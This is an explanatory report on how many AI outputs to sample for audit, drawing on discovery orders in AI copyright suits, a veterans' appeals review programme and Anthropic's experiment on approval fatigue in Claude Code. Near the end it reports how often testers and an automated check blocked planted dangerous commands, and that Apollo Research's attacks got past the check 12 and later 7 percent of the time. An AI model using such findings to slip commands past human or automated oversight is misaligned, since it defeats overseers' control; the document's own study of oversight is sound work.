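But the department chooses the experts and may pay them, although the guide advises it to look outside its own organisation and to manage conflicts of interest. A more serious gap is that Level I systems need no peer review, so a system that a department wrongly puts in Level I escapes the check that could have exposed the mistake. The government could close part of this gap by choosing reviewers itself for a random selection of Level I assessments.

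The benefits office can audit its labels in the same way. Each week a caseworker from outside the team could take 200 random outputs from Tier 1, read the files without seeing the labels and assign a tier to each. The office would mix in some outputs from other tiers so that the caseworker couldn't guess the answer. If Tier 1 has 7,000 outputs a week and four of the 200 belong in Tier 3, the office is probably mislabelling about 140 a week, though this estimate is rough because it depends on only four cases.

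The auditors should count labels that are too low separately from those that are too high. In an average, four labels that were too low would cancel out four that were too high, even though four people had missed a review they needed. Most of the audit should go to the lowest tiers, where routine review is least likely to reveal a wrong label.

The office could also check its tiers by adding up the money it restores after appeals and complaints and sorting it by the original tier, as Utah's evaluators did with court awards. If it keeps paying back hundreds of pounds on Tier 1 outputs, its labels are too low. A lack of such repayments is much weaker evidence that the labels are right, since many people never appeal.

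The office should also act on what an audit finds. If the auditors keep finding suspensions in Tier 1, the office should move every suspension to Tier 3 until it has fixed the rule, and have caseworkers recheck those it has already sent. The auditors should report to someone other than the manager whose budget pays for the extra reviews.

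## How many outputs should be sampled?

To audit its tiers, the benefits office has to decide how many outputs to check. Thirty random checks will usually find an error that affects one output in ten, but measuring a very rare error can take millions of checks. In *Concord Music v. Anthropic*, a US court used proportionality to decide how many chatbot records Anthropic should hand over.

### Six months of chats

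The music publishers Concord, Universal and ABKCO accuse Anthropic of training Claude on the lyrics to about 500 songs and letting it reproduce them for users. They asked for users' prompts and Claude's outputs from September 2023 to March 2024. Both sides agreed that evidence of how people typically used Claude could be relevant, whether or not it involved those songs, but searching every record for it was impractical. In March 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California decided in *Order Resolving Discovery Disputes* that a "statistically significant sample" would be proportional to the needs of the case.

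The court also required Anthropic to search the records for each sufficiently distinctive song title within 20 words of "lyrics". The publishers therefore got a targeted search for known songs and a random sample for questions about ordinary use. The court barred Anthropic from arguing later that the sample didn't represent the six months, which removed one reason for the kind of dispute Duffy and the Kansas hospital had after the hospital drew its sample.

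Concord Music Group and Anthropic still disagreed on sample size in their *Joint Discovery Submission Regarding Dispute as to Sampling Protocol* (2025), with Concord proposing 24.5 million records and Anthropic 1 million. The publishers wanted enough records to study rare events, such as an Anthropic founder using Claude to look for lyrics. Anthropic replied that the publishers had called lyric requests widespread and were now treating them as rare. Both arguments have some force, because a sample that measures ordinary use well can still miss a single revealing chat.

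### How the court reached 5 million

Judge Susan van Keulen settled the matter in May 2025 in *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions*. The parties had agreed on a confidence level of 95 percent, which means that about 95 of every 100 samples drawn this way would give an estimate within the margin of error. At that level, Z in the formula below is 1.96. The parties had also agreed on an expected base rate (p) of 0.00006, or six relevant records in every 100,000.

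They disagreed about the relative margin of error (E), which is the uncertainty of an estimate as a percentage of the estimate itself. The publishers wanted 5 percent and Anthropic offered 25 percent. At the hearing, the two sides' experts both accepted that anything from 10 to 25 percent would be statistically valid. The standard formula for the number of records (n) is:

n = Z²(1 − p) ÷ (p × E²)

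With the agreed values, 1.96² × 0.99994 ÷ 0.00006 is about 64,023, so n = 64,023 ÷ E².

| Relative margin of error | Records needed | Relevant records expected in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.02 million | 61 |
| 11.3% | 5 million | 300 |
| 10% | 6.4 million | 384 |
| 5% | 25.6 million | 1,537 |

The publishers' figure of 24.5 million is slightly lower than the formula gives. This may be because statisticians reduce the required sample size a little when the sample makes up a noticeable share of all the records.

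Van Keulen ordered 5 million prompt-output pairs and gave the margin as about 11.3 percent. Since 5 million is a round number and 11.3 percent is not, she probably chose the number of records first. The formula had narrowed the choice to between 1 million and 6.4 million, and she chose within that range by weighing the burden against the needs of the case, without assigning a dollar value to either.

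Van Keulen also had a reason to trust Anthropic's expert less. The expert's written declaration cited an article under a title and authors that Claude had invented while formatting the reference. Anthropic's lawyers said a manual check of the citations had missed the mistake. She struck out the paragraph containing the citation and said the error had damaged the declaration's credibility, which was a factor in her conclusion.

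### Why halving the margin takes four times the records

Halving the margin E quadruples the sample size n, because E is squared in the formula. Larger counts vary less by chance relative to their size. A sample of 5 million should contain about 300 relevant records, but the actual number will typically vary by about the square root of 300, or 17.3. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives a margin of 34, which is 11.3 percent of 300. A sample four times as large should contain about 1,200 relevant records, and the same calculation gives a margin of 68. The margin has doubled while the count has quadrupled, so the relative margin is half as large.

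Precision therefore depends on how many relevant records the sample contains and, as Anthropic pointed out, hardly at all on what share of all the records it covers. A sample of five million records gives almost the same margin of error whether it comes from 500 million records or 5 billion.

### Half from before the lawsuit

Anthropic had wanted every record to have the same chance of selection. Van Keulen instead ordered 2.5 million random records from 22 September to 18 October 2023, before the lawsuit, and 2.5 million from the following five months. The publishers say Anthropic added its copyright safeguards only after they sued, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that it had long used safeguards and later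 strengthened them. Splitting the sample helps both sides test these claims.

The split also makes the overall estimate less precise than the order suggests. Half of the sample comes from 27 of the 183 days, so an estimate for the whole six months has to give outputs from those days less weight. If people used Claude equally often every day, the margin of error for the whole period would be about 14 percent instead of 11.3 percent. For each half of the sample alone, it would be 16 percent.

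Anthropic also objected to favouring particular periods because the publishers' own investigators were asking Claude for lyrics around the time of the complaint, which could make such requests look more common than they were. The March order had already partly addressed this by requiring Anthropic to identify the investigators' accounts it knew about, so analysts could remove those records before estimating what ordinary users did.

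### The same number in the OpenAI cases

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI over its use of their articles to build ChatGPT. The magistrate judge, Ona Wang, raised the possibility that people who use ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might delete their chats afterwards, so the surviving records would understate how often this happens. In June 2025 OpenAI drafted a *Proposed Order re: Conversation Data Sampling* for the US District Court for the Southern District of New York. It called for two samples of 5 million records each, one drawn from all the chats in one month and the other excluding deleted and temporary chats, and a comparison of how often the newspapers' names and the word "paywall" came up in each.

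OpenAI took the figure of 5 million from *Concord*, but a sample of that size gives a margin of 11.3 percent only if the base rate is 0.006 percent. According to OpenAI (2025), the newspapers and their expert estimated that between 0.001 and 0.006 percent of chats were relevant to their claims. At 0.001 percent, a sample of 5 million would contain only about 50 relevant chats, and the margin would be about 28 percent. Comparing two samples also combines their uncertainties. A company that copies another's sampling rate without checking its own base rate would have the same problem.

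A sample of surviving records cannot establish what a company has already lost, such as the missing UBS tapes in *Zubulake*. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the newspapers have asked for sanctions against OpenAI, accusing it of deleting chat logs.

### Twenty million conversations and their owners

The newspapers first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion chats to search for evidence of copying, then asked the court for 120 million, and finally accepted 20 million, the most OpenAI had offered. The chats weren't searchable in storage, so OpenAI began decompressing them and removing identifying details. In October 2025 the newspapers asked for all 20 million, and OpenAI refused.

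OpenAI objected that the chats belonged to people who weren't part of the lawsuit and had no chance to object. A chat about someone's finances or immigration status is still private after their name is removed. OpenAI offered to search for chats that matched the newspapers' articles, and to use summary data about the rest. By the newspapers' own estimate, only 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million chats would have been relevant in this way.

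Judge Wang's *Order* of November 2025 required OpenAI to produce the full sample. OpenAI had relied on *Concord* to justify its sampling method, but a later order in that case required all 5 million records to be handed over. Wang faulted OpenAI for not explaining why that order shouldn't guide her too. OpenAI answered that Anthropic had volunteered to hand over its whole sample, so the California court had not weighed users' privacy in the same way.

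When Wang reconsidered in December, she found that chats without copied text were also relevant, because they could bear on OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the safeguards she thought sufficient: cutting the volume from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, removing identifying details, and restricting by court order how the parties could use the data.

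In January 2026 Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes him saying she had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance. He also rejected the argument that handing over the logs would invade users' privacy, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

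Sampling made this disclosure smaller, but 20 million chats still expose a great many people. Their loss of privacy is a burden that staff hours don't measure. A bank that reads its customers' chats to check an AI assistant imposes the same kind of burden, so it has a reason to sample no more chats than it needs, even if software reads them for almost nothing.

### Twenty-four matches

In October 2026 OpenAI told the court that its expert had found 24 instances of verbatim copying in the 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). OpenAI also said the publishers' experts had found similarly tiny rates.

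The 24 instances in the sample of 20 million chats amount to 1.2 per million, about one-fiftieth of the base rate in *Concord*, although verbatim copying is a narrower category than relevant lyrics records. With so few instances, even a sample this large leaves a relative margin of error of about 40 percent. A sample of 1 million would probably have contained one instance or none. OpenAI can fairly call copying rare in this sample, but the newspapers can also fairly call it frequent, because if the same rate held throughout, every 10 billion chats would include about 12,000 copies.

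The rate may have changed over time. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce logs from before it introduced a filter that blocks the copying of protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The order covered 88 million logs, in sets of 78 million and 10 million, and ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a site that follows AI copyright cases, quotes her instruction to the parties to agree on how to protect users' privacy.

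### Where the cases stood in late 2026

Neither court has decided whether the companies broke the law. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, reports that the parties asked Stein in September to rule without a trial, and that on 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups. Stein had not ruled when Hendrix wrote on 11 November. The news publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

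In April 2026, Judge Eumi Lee in California postponed deadlines by about 90 days to coordinate *Concord* with two newer cases about lyrics. In *Order Regarding Temporary Stay of Related Actions*, she also asked whether one of the new cases could go ahead on a few representative songs. That would extend sampling from chat records to the claims themselves. She has since dismissed the publishers' claims in a second suit, which covers more than 20,000 songs, but allowed them to amend the complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

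Lee heard arguments in the original case on 21 October and had not ruled when PayAuthors reported on it three days later. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* describes her as open to part of Anthropic's defence. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that at a later hearing she complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of outputs in dispute. Five million records won't do much to clarify those categories, and reviewers need to agree on what counts as an error before they can tally errors.

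In July a judge in the lyrics litigation also told Anthropic to preserve a much larger sample of more than 500 million randomly selected prompts and outputs, plus records from a certain period that contain relevant terms (Mealey's, *Anthropic Must Preserve More Than 500 Million Claude Prompts, Outputs, Judge Says*, 2026). Keeping a record takes much less work than examining it, so preserving a hundred times as many can be proportionate. A company that deploys AI could store far more outputs than it reviews, in case it later learns what to look for.

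### Estimating, finding and correcting

The courts in these cases were collecting evidence for lawsuits, so applying the cases to AI oversight is an inference. The right sample depends first on whether an organisation wants to estimate an error rate, find out whether an error ever happens, or correct the errors.

Estimating a rate usually takes the most checks. The next table applies the *Concord* formula, still at 95 percent confidence, to more common errors.

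| Base rate | Checks for a 25% margin | Checks for a 10% margin | Checks for a 5% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 553 | 3,457 | 13,830 |
| 1% | 6,085 | 38,032 | 152,127 |
| 0.1% | 61,404 | 383,776 | 1.5 million |

A few people can measure an error rate of 10 percent fairly well, but not one of 0.006 percent, because reading 5 million records at one minute each would take about 83,000 hours. The *Concord* sample was practical because software could search it for lyrics.

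The formula also requires guessing the base rate. An organisation can avoid this by drawing random outputs until it has found a fixed number of errors. After 100 errors, the margin of error is about 20 percent of the estimated rate, whatever the base rate is.

Finding at least one example takes far fewer checks. If errors occur independently at rate p, the chance that n random checks contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when n is about 3 ÷ p. At the *Concord* base rate, a random sample of about 50,000 records, a hundredth of what the court ordered, would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one relevant record. Someone who already suspects where the errors are can find one with even fewer checks by looking there, as Zubulake did when she chose her supervisor's tapes.

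The same calculation in reverse gives the rule of three. If n random checks find no errors, the error rate is below about 3 ÷ n, with 95 percent confidence. If the benefits office checks 300 random letters and finds no errors, the error rate is probably below 1 percent. But if the office sends 10,000 letters a week, almost 100 of them could still be wrong.

This assumes that reviewers recognise every error they see. If they catch only 70 percent of errors, 300 clean checks only put the error rate below about 1.4 percent. Reviewers who miss most errors can make a poor system look excellent. The same risk applies to programmes that check human decisions, such as the one for US veterans' appeals.

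The rule of three also gives some support to the newspapers' demand for whole chats. A search for matching text may miss copies that differ slightly from the original. Suppose people read 3,000 of the chats that didn't match and found no copies. By the rule, fewer than 0.1 percent of the unmatched chats would contain copies, but 0.1 percent of 20 million is 20,000, far more than the newspapers' highest estimate of 1,200 relevant chats. Showing that the search had missed little would take a very large sample and probably more software.

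Random sampling is a poor way to correct errors. If 100 of 10,000 outputs are wrong, 500 random checks will include about five of the wrong ones. If the office knows of a group of 500 outputs in which one in ten is wrong, checking that group instead would include 50 wrong outputs for the same effort. The office needs random checks to discover such groups, but it should then direct most of its correction work to them.

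### Dividing 500 checks among four tiers

The benefits office has to divide its audit among tiers that differ in size, error rate and stakes. The statistician Jerzy Neyman showed in 1934 how to get the most precise overall estimate from a fixed number of checks. Each tier should get checks in proportion to:

N × √(p(1 − p))

N is the number of outputs in the tier and p is its error rate. The square root measures how much the results vary between outputs. A tier in which nearly every output is correct needs fewer checks for its size, because its results vary little.

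Suppose the office sends 10,000 outputs a week and has time to recheck 500 of them after routine review. The error rates and losses below are invented, and the rates are for errors that routine review missed.

| Tier | Outputs a week | Error rate | Loss per error | Checks to estimate the number of errors | Checks to estimate the total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,000 | 1% | £10 | 278 | 14 |
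| 2 | 2,400 | 4% | £100 | 188 | 97 |
| 3 | 500 | 2% | £2,000 | 28 | 289 |
| 4 | 100 | 2% | £10,000 | 6 | 100 |

For the number of errors, the formula gives 696 for Tier 1, 470 for Tier 2, 70 for Tier 3 and 14 for Tier 4, a total of about 1,251. Tier 1 therefore gets 696 ÷ 1,251 of the 500 checks, or 278. Tier 1 gets more checks than Tier 2 because it is larger, although its error rate is lower.

An office that cares about harm should multiply each tier's figure by the loss per error. Tier 4 would then get 210 checks, but it has only 100 outputs, so the office checks them all and divides the other 400 checks among the remaining tiers. The expected loss is about £50,000 a week, and this division estimates it with a margin of about £14,000 either way. If the checks were divided to count errors instead, the margin would be roughly £120,000, because a single error among the six Tier 4 checks would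 add £167,000 to the estimate.

If checks take longer in some tiers than in others, the office should also divide each tier's figure by the square root of the time per check. A tier whose outputs take nine times as long to recheck would get a third as many checks as it otherwise would.

### Why no tier should go unchecked

Neyman's method depends on estimated error rates, and in Tier 1 the estimate could easily be out of date. Fourteen checks with no errors would only put the rate below about 19 percent. If a software update pushed the true rate from 1 to 10 percent, the office would have about a 23 percent chance of seeing no errors that week.

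An error rate of zero would be worse still, because the formula would give that tier no checks and the office would never find out if the rate changed. A supposedly harmless tier may also contain mislabeled outputs, such as a suspension of benefits, and the loss figures don't account for these errors.

A minimum number of checks solves this. Moving 86 checks from Tier 3 to Tier 1 would bring Tier 1 up to 100 and widen the margin for the total loss only from about £14,000 to £17,500. A week with no errors found would then indicate that Tier 1's error rate is below 3 percent, and ten such weeks would indicate that it is below 0.3 percent if nothing had changed in the meantime. The office may not need to move any checks, because an outside caseworker already reads 200 Tier 1 outputs a week to see if they are in the right tier and could look for other mistakes at the same time.

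### Errors that come together

AI errors often share a cause. If a template contains the wrong appeal deadline, every letter based on it will repeat the error. A random sample from all of last month's letters still gives a fair estimate for that month, because every letter had the same chance of selection. The simple formulas fail when people sample outputs in groups or use last month's error rate to predict next month's.

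Suppose the office draws 50 batches of 20 letters, because checking a whole batch is convenient. It has 1,000 letters, but if letters in the same batch tend to be right or wrong together, the later letters in a batch add little information. Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

In this formula, m is the number of letters from each batch and ρ (rho) is how strongly errors within a batch are correlated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3, or 6.7, so the 1,000 letters provide about as much information as 149 independent ones. If all of them are correct, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 2 percent on the error rate, instead of 0.3 percent. Drawing one letter from each of many batches avoids most of this loss of information.

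Errors can also cluster in time. Suppose the system sends about 60 outputs an hour, day and night, and a fault makes every output wrong between 2 and 3 a.m. on Tuesday. An office that checks 168 random outputs from the whole week has about a 36 percent chance of missing the fault. If it instead checks one random output from each of the 168 hours, it will always include one of the wrong ones.

The same reasoning supports van Keulen's decision to sample before and after the lawsuit, and Wang's order for logs from before OpenAI's filter. An organisation should draw a separate sample after every change to its model, instructions or filters. It shouldn't combine the new results with the old ones until it has some evidence that the error rate stayed the same.

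### What to do after a bad sample

An organisation should decide in advance which result will make it check more, since a manager who has just seen a bad sample can usually find a reason to call it bad luck. Suppose the benefits office checks 100 Tier 1 outputs a week, and about one is normally wrong. It could decide to check more whenever it finds four or more errors in a week. If the error rate hasn't changed, this would happen by chance in about 2 percent of weeks, or about once a year. If the error rate has risen to 5 percent, there is a 74 percent chance that the office will find at least four errors in the first week, and a 93 percent chance that it will do so within two.

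After an alarm, the office could draw a new random sample of 400 outputs, which would halve its margin of error. Including the original 100 would make the rate look too high, since the office is checking again only because those 100 were unusually bad. Sampling in two stages resembles the test run in *McPeek*, where the judge used a small search to decide whether a larger one was worthwhile. If the office can't spare anyone for the extra checks, it should hold back that type of letter until it can.

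Someone should also read the errors before the larger sample is complete. If three of the four letters give the same wrong deadline, the office should search every letter for that date and correct them all, much as Anthropic had to search for song titles. It doesn't need a precise error rate first. In Tier 4, one error that could lead to a claimant losing their home should be enough to start such a search.

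The office should be slower to reduce its checks than to increase them. One clean sample of 100 is weak evidence of a recovery, because a system with a 2 percent error rate would produce a clean sample in about 13 percent of weeks. The office could wait for 300 clean checks in a row, which would put the rate below 1 percent. But a system with a normal error rate of 1 percent would have only about a 5 percent chance of passing that test on any given 300 checks. A more practical rule would be to return to 100 checks a week once a sample of 400 contains no more than four errors.

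## Does human review catch the errors it is meant to catch?

Human review often misses the errors it is meant to catch. For more than a decade, lawyers at a US agency that decides veterans' appeals checked a random share of its draft decisions, but the checked decisions did no better in court than the rest. In a 2026 experiment, people who approved an AI agent's commands one by one stopped only about one dangerous command in seven. An organisation can't know what its reviewers' time is worth until it has measured what share of errors they catch, which it can do by planting errors for them to find.

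### A second look at veterans' appeals

The Board of Veterans' Appeals hears from veterans who disagree with the government's decision on their benefits, usually for a disability. About 90 judges used to decide some 50,000 cases a year, and a single case file can run to thousands of pages. A veteran who loses can appeal to the US Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims, which often remands the case (sends it back to the Board for another look).

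In 1998 the Board set up a quality review programme. A team of full-time staff attorneys reviewed a random 5 to 10 percent of the judges' draft decisions. If an attorney found a legal error, the team wrote the judge a memo so the judge could correct the draft before issuing it. The programme was supposed to measure accuracy and reduce remands.

Random selection made the programme a natural experiment, because the reviewed drafts should have resembled the others except for the review. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) compared the two groups using data on nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. It found that review had "no appreciable effects" on how often veterans appealed or how often the court sent cases back. A small sample is unlikely to explain this result, because even a 5 percent review rate would yield about 30,000 reviewed decisions, and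 the researchers describe their estimates as precise.

Over the same period, the Board told Congress and the public that 91 to 95 percent of its decisions were accurate. But the court sent back nearly three-quarters of the appealed decisions that the reviewers had passed as free of error, according to *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, an article from SIEPR, the Stanford institute where Ho is a senior fellow. In SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, two of the researchers report that the reviewers identified defective reasoning one-sixth as often as the court did in the same decisions.

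If the memos taught judges to write better decisions in general, the study could have missed that benefit, because it compared reviewed cases with unreviewed ones and both would have improved. But the court kept sending back most of the decisions that veterans appealed, so there is little sign of a large general improvement.

### Why 94 percent and 80 percent can both be true

The gap between the Board's accuracy rate and its record in court exists partly because the court sees only the decisions that veterans appeal. The Board says that veterans appeal less than 8 percent of its decisions. If they appeal 8 percent and the court sends back 80 percent of those, it sends back about 6 percent of all decisions. The Board could then be right about 94 percent of the time, but only if every decision that nobody appealed was correct.

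Even allowing for this arithmetic, the decisions that reviewers passed should have done far better on appeal than the others if the reviewers had recognised the errors the court looks for.

Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that the programme was probably ineffective "by design", because the accuracy target conflicted with correcting errors. Every error the reviewers recorded lowered the figure the Board showed to Congress, and SIEPR reports that such performance figures affected the Board's funding. David Ames, one of the researchers, used to run the review office and said that some of the Board's most talented attorneys had been producing "an essentially arbitrary number". Ames isn't a neutral witness, but few outsiders could have known how the office counted errors.

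The Board has a reasonable defence. It told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that the court reverses only one or two dozen decisions a year out of 7,000 to 9,000 appeals. Most remands come from an agreement between the two sides' lawyers, often without a judge examining the case. Hennings (2026), a former Board judge who now works at a law firm for veterans, adds in *7 Years of the Appeals Modernization Act* that when the court sends a case back because the Board explained its decision badly, the Board often reaches the same result with better-written reasons.

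So a remand doesn't prove that the Board wrongly refused a veteran. But court officials told GAO that these agreements generally involve acknowledging that the department made a mistake or needs more information. Each remand also makes the veteran wait months or years longer, and the programme was meant to reduce remands, including those that turn out to change nothing.

### How a review standard can protect the score

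GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023) describes a narrow review task. Reviewers worked from checklists and, to respect the judges' independence, counted only errors that the Board considered "undebatable". The office's chief and a majority of its attorneys had to agree before the office could report an error to the judge. Yet about three-quarters of the court's recorded reasons for remands concerned inadequate explanations. Whether an explanation is adequate is usually debatable, so the standard excluded much of what the court objected to.

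In an invented example, 100 drafts include six with an undebatable error, such as ignoring a claim the veteran made, and 20 others with poor explanations. Under the narrow standard, the office reports 94 percent accuracy. If it also counted the poor explanations, it would report 74 percent, even though the decisions were no worse. Reviewers who got better at noticing bad reasoning would make their agency appear to be failing.

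A larger sample wouldn't have solved this problem. The Board checked about 300 drafts a month, enough for a yearly margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. In the 2022 financial year it found errors in 144 of the 1,779 drafts it sampled from its newer appeals process, an accuracy rate of 91.9 percent. This rate precisely estimates how often decisions are free of undebatable errors, but it is weak evidence of how often they would survive in court.

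The programme also could not have corrected many errors outside its sample. The Board issued 23,529 decisions under the newer process that year. At the sample's error rate, about 1,900 of them would have contained an undebatable error, and the reviewers found 144.

GAO found that nobody checked whether judges corrected the errors raised in memos, which judges were free to ignore. One official calculated the accuracy rate, and nobody checked the work. The Board had also lost the original error data for two of the four years GAO examined.

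### What the Board has changed

GAO made four recommendations. The Board agreed, at least in principle, to write down how it calculates the accuracy rate, to track what judges do with the reviewers' feedback, and to study the causes of common errors and remands. It refused to study whether its judges decide consistently, arguing that this could threaten their independence.

Since January 2024, more than one official has taken part in the calculation, according to GAO's *Board of Veterans Appeals*. Judges must now reply in writing to each memo. The Board says they rejected only 0.35 percent of the feedback between October 2023 and April 2024. If that is right, judges' refusal to accept feedback is not the main obstacle today. But a judge can accept every memo and still issue decisions that the court sends back, if the memos address different problems from the ones the court finds.

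GAO wanted documents proving the changes, and in December 2025 it still listed all four recommendations as open. That month, a House member introduced *H.R. 6698* (2025), which would require the Board to identify the factors behind remands in its annual report.

Hennings reports that in the 2024 financial year the reviewers found 159 errors in 3,598 decisions, so at least 95.6 percent had none. This is slightly better than the 91 to 95 percent in earlier years. The court still sends back about 80 percent of the decisions it reviews.

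GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2026) reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs had 367 uses of AI in December 2025, up from 40 in 2023, and expects generative AI to be capable of making preliminary decisions on disability claims. The department's inspector general has already found legal or procedural problems in almost all the automated decisions and letters it reviewed on death benefits. If reviewers checked AI-written refusals only for undebatable errors, a well-written refusal with weak reasoning could easily pass.

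### What lawyers thought they had found

People can also overestimate their own work when they aren't trying to keep a score high. In 1985 the information scientists David Blair and M. E. Maron published a test of how well lawyers could search about 40,000 documents for a large lawsuit. The lawyers and their assistants kept changing their search terms until they believed they had found at least 75 percent of the relevant documents. Blair and Maron then sampled the documents the searches had not returned and asked the lawyers to judge their relevance, without telling them where the documents came from. On average, the searches had found about 20 percent of the relevant documents.

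Most of the documents the searches returned were relevant, so the lawyers had good reason to be pleased with them, but they couldn't see what was missing. A search for "accident", for example, would not return a letter that called the same event an "incident" or a "problem".

Searching a database is a different task from checking an output, but reviewers of AI can also make the mistake of judging their work by what they find. A caseworker who catches several errors a day sees evidence of careful work but doesn't see the errors they missed. To find those, someone has to check a sample of what the caseworker approved.

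### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Claude Code used to ask its user for permission before running most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97 percent of these requests, but that alone doesn't prove inattention, because most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve those too.

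To find out what people miss, Anthropic paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

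Anthropic also reports how often one caught a command that the other missed, and the remaining numbers follow from that.

| | Software blocked it | Software allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both approvals would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the software stopped by itself. The testers caught about 15 percent of the commands the software caught, but only 5 percent of those it missed, where their review mattered most. Six cases are too few to measure this difference well.

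The testers also got worse over a session, refusing about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early on and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Those who reached 50 requests may have worked fast and read little from the start, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline.

One reason someone might approve a dangerous command is automation bias, the tendency to accept an output because a machine produced it. A tester who trusts Claude might read the command closely and still assume it is safe. Another is that dangerous commands are rare, so after dozens of safe requests, people learn that clicking "approve" works. The experiment can't separate these causes. A follow-up could tell half the testers that a human colleague had written the command, and vary how many dangerous commands each tester saw. If testers refused more of the commands attributed to a colleague, that would point to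 automation bias.

There are good reasons not to apply the 13.6 percent figure everywhere. Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when users let it work without interruption. The testers were also not protecting their own files, and a programmer who could lose a week's work might be more careful. But real users don't seem very vigilant either. Anthropic found that 62 percent of them had at some point switched off permission requests or told Claude Code to stop asking about a type of shell command.

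Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because an AI model graded the harm and users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

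People seem to pay more attention when a request gives them something substantial to decide. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents before starting a task, compared with 3 percent of requests about single commands. Some probably reject a plan because they have changed their minds, so the 39 percent doesn't measure how often users catch errors. Still, the difference suggests that the same people can review seriously when they have less to review.

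In August 2026 Anthropic began making the automated check the default for individual and team subscribers. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that it is better than constant requests for approval but points out that it would still have let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands. In another test, the safety company Apollo Research designed attacks to get past the check. The check missed 12 percent of them at first and 7 percent after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice makes sense if the reviewer studies one important change, but the experiment gives little reason to expect much from a reviewer who clicks to approve a request in the middle of other work.

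### Fewer reviews can catch more

Applying these findings to the division of review time is an inference. The earlier calculation for invoices and contracts assumed that a reviewer's catch rate depends only on the minutes spent on each output. If the catch rate also falls as the number of outputs rises, the best way to divide review time changes.

Suppose a caseworker has 300 minutes to review 300 letters, 30 of which are wrong. As in the earlier example, a one-minute review catches about 15 percent of errors and a five-minute review catches 51 percent. The caseworker can read every letter for one minute or a random 60 for five minutes each. The second row below shows the result if the catch rate drops to 30 percent of its starting level after 50 letters, roughly the decline in Anthropic's experiment.

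| | Errors caught in 300 one-minute reviews | Errors caught in 60 five-minute reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Attention stays constant | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| Attention falls after 50 letters | 1.8 | 2.7 |

If the caseworker's attention stays constant, reading every letter quickly catches more errors, because the first minute on a letter finds the most. When attention falls, reviewing 60 letters for longer catches about 50 percent more errors than reading them all quickly, even though nobody looks at the other 240. If the office could pick 60 letters that were twice as likely as average to be wrong, the caseworker would catch about 5.4 errors.

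The result assumes that attention declines with the number of decisions. If it declines with hours worked instead, the longer reviews lose their advantage and the office would do better to give its caseworkers breaks. Unread letters also need some other protection, such as a software check or random checks after release, and any letter that could lead to someone losing their home should be among the 60 that caseworkers read.

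### Planting errors on purpose

The office can measure its catch rate much as Anthropic did. Each month it could take 100 letters it has carefully confirmed are correct, put one realistic error into each, and place them at random points in the caseworkers' queues. The system would stop these letters from reaching claimants, whatever the caseworkers decided. At ten minutes a letter, the test would take about 17 hours of review time a month.

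If caseworkers caught 70 of the 100 errors, their catch rate would be about 70 percent, with a margin of error of 9 percentage points. With only 20 planted errors, the margin would be 20 points. The office should also record results separately for each kind of error and time of day. Caseworkers could average 70 percent while catching nearly every wrong amount but missing nearly every case where the AI system ignored an eviction notice.

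The office also needs to count false alarms, because a caseworker who rejected every letter would catch every planted error. To count them, it could have a second caseworker check some of the rejected letters without knowing the first one's decision.

Planted errors are useful only if they resemble real ones. A misspelled name is easy to insert and easy to spot, so a test full of misspellings would make the caseworkers look better at catching errors than they are. The office could instead copy errors found through appeals and complaints. The Board of Veterans' Appeals could have mixed in old drafts of decisions that the court later sent back. If its reviewers had passed most of them, the Board would have had early evidence that its standard was too narrow.

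Caseworkers should know that the office plants errors, but not when. Knowing may make them more attentive, which would distort a one-off test but is a benefit if the tests are permanent. Some airport scanners similarly insert images of weapons into pictures of real bags, which tests the staff and gives them something to find.

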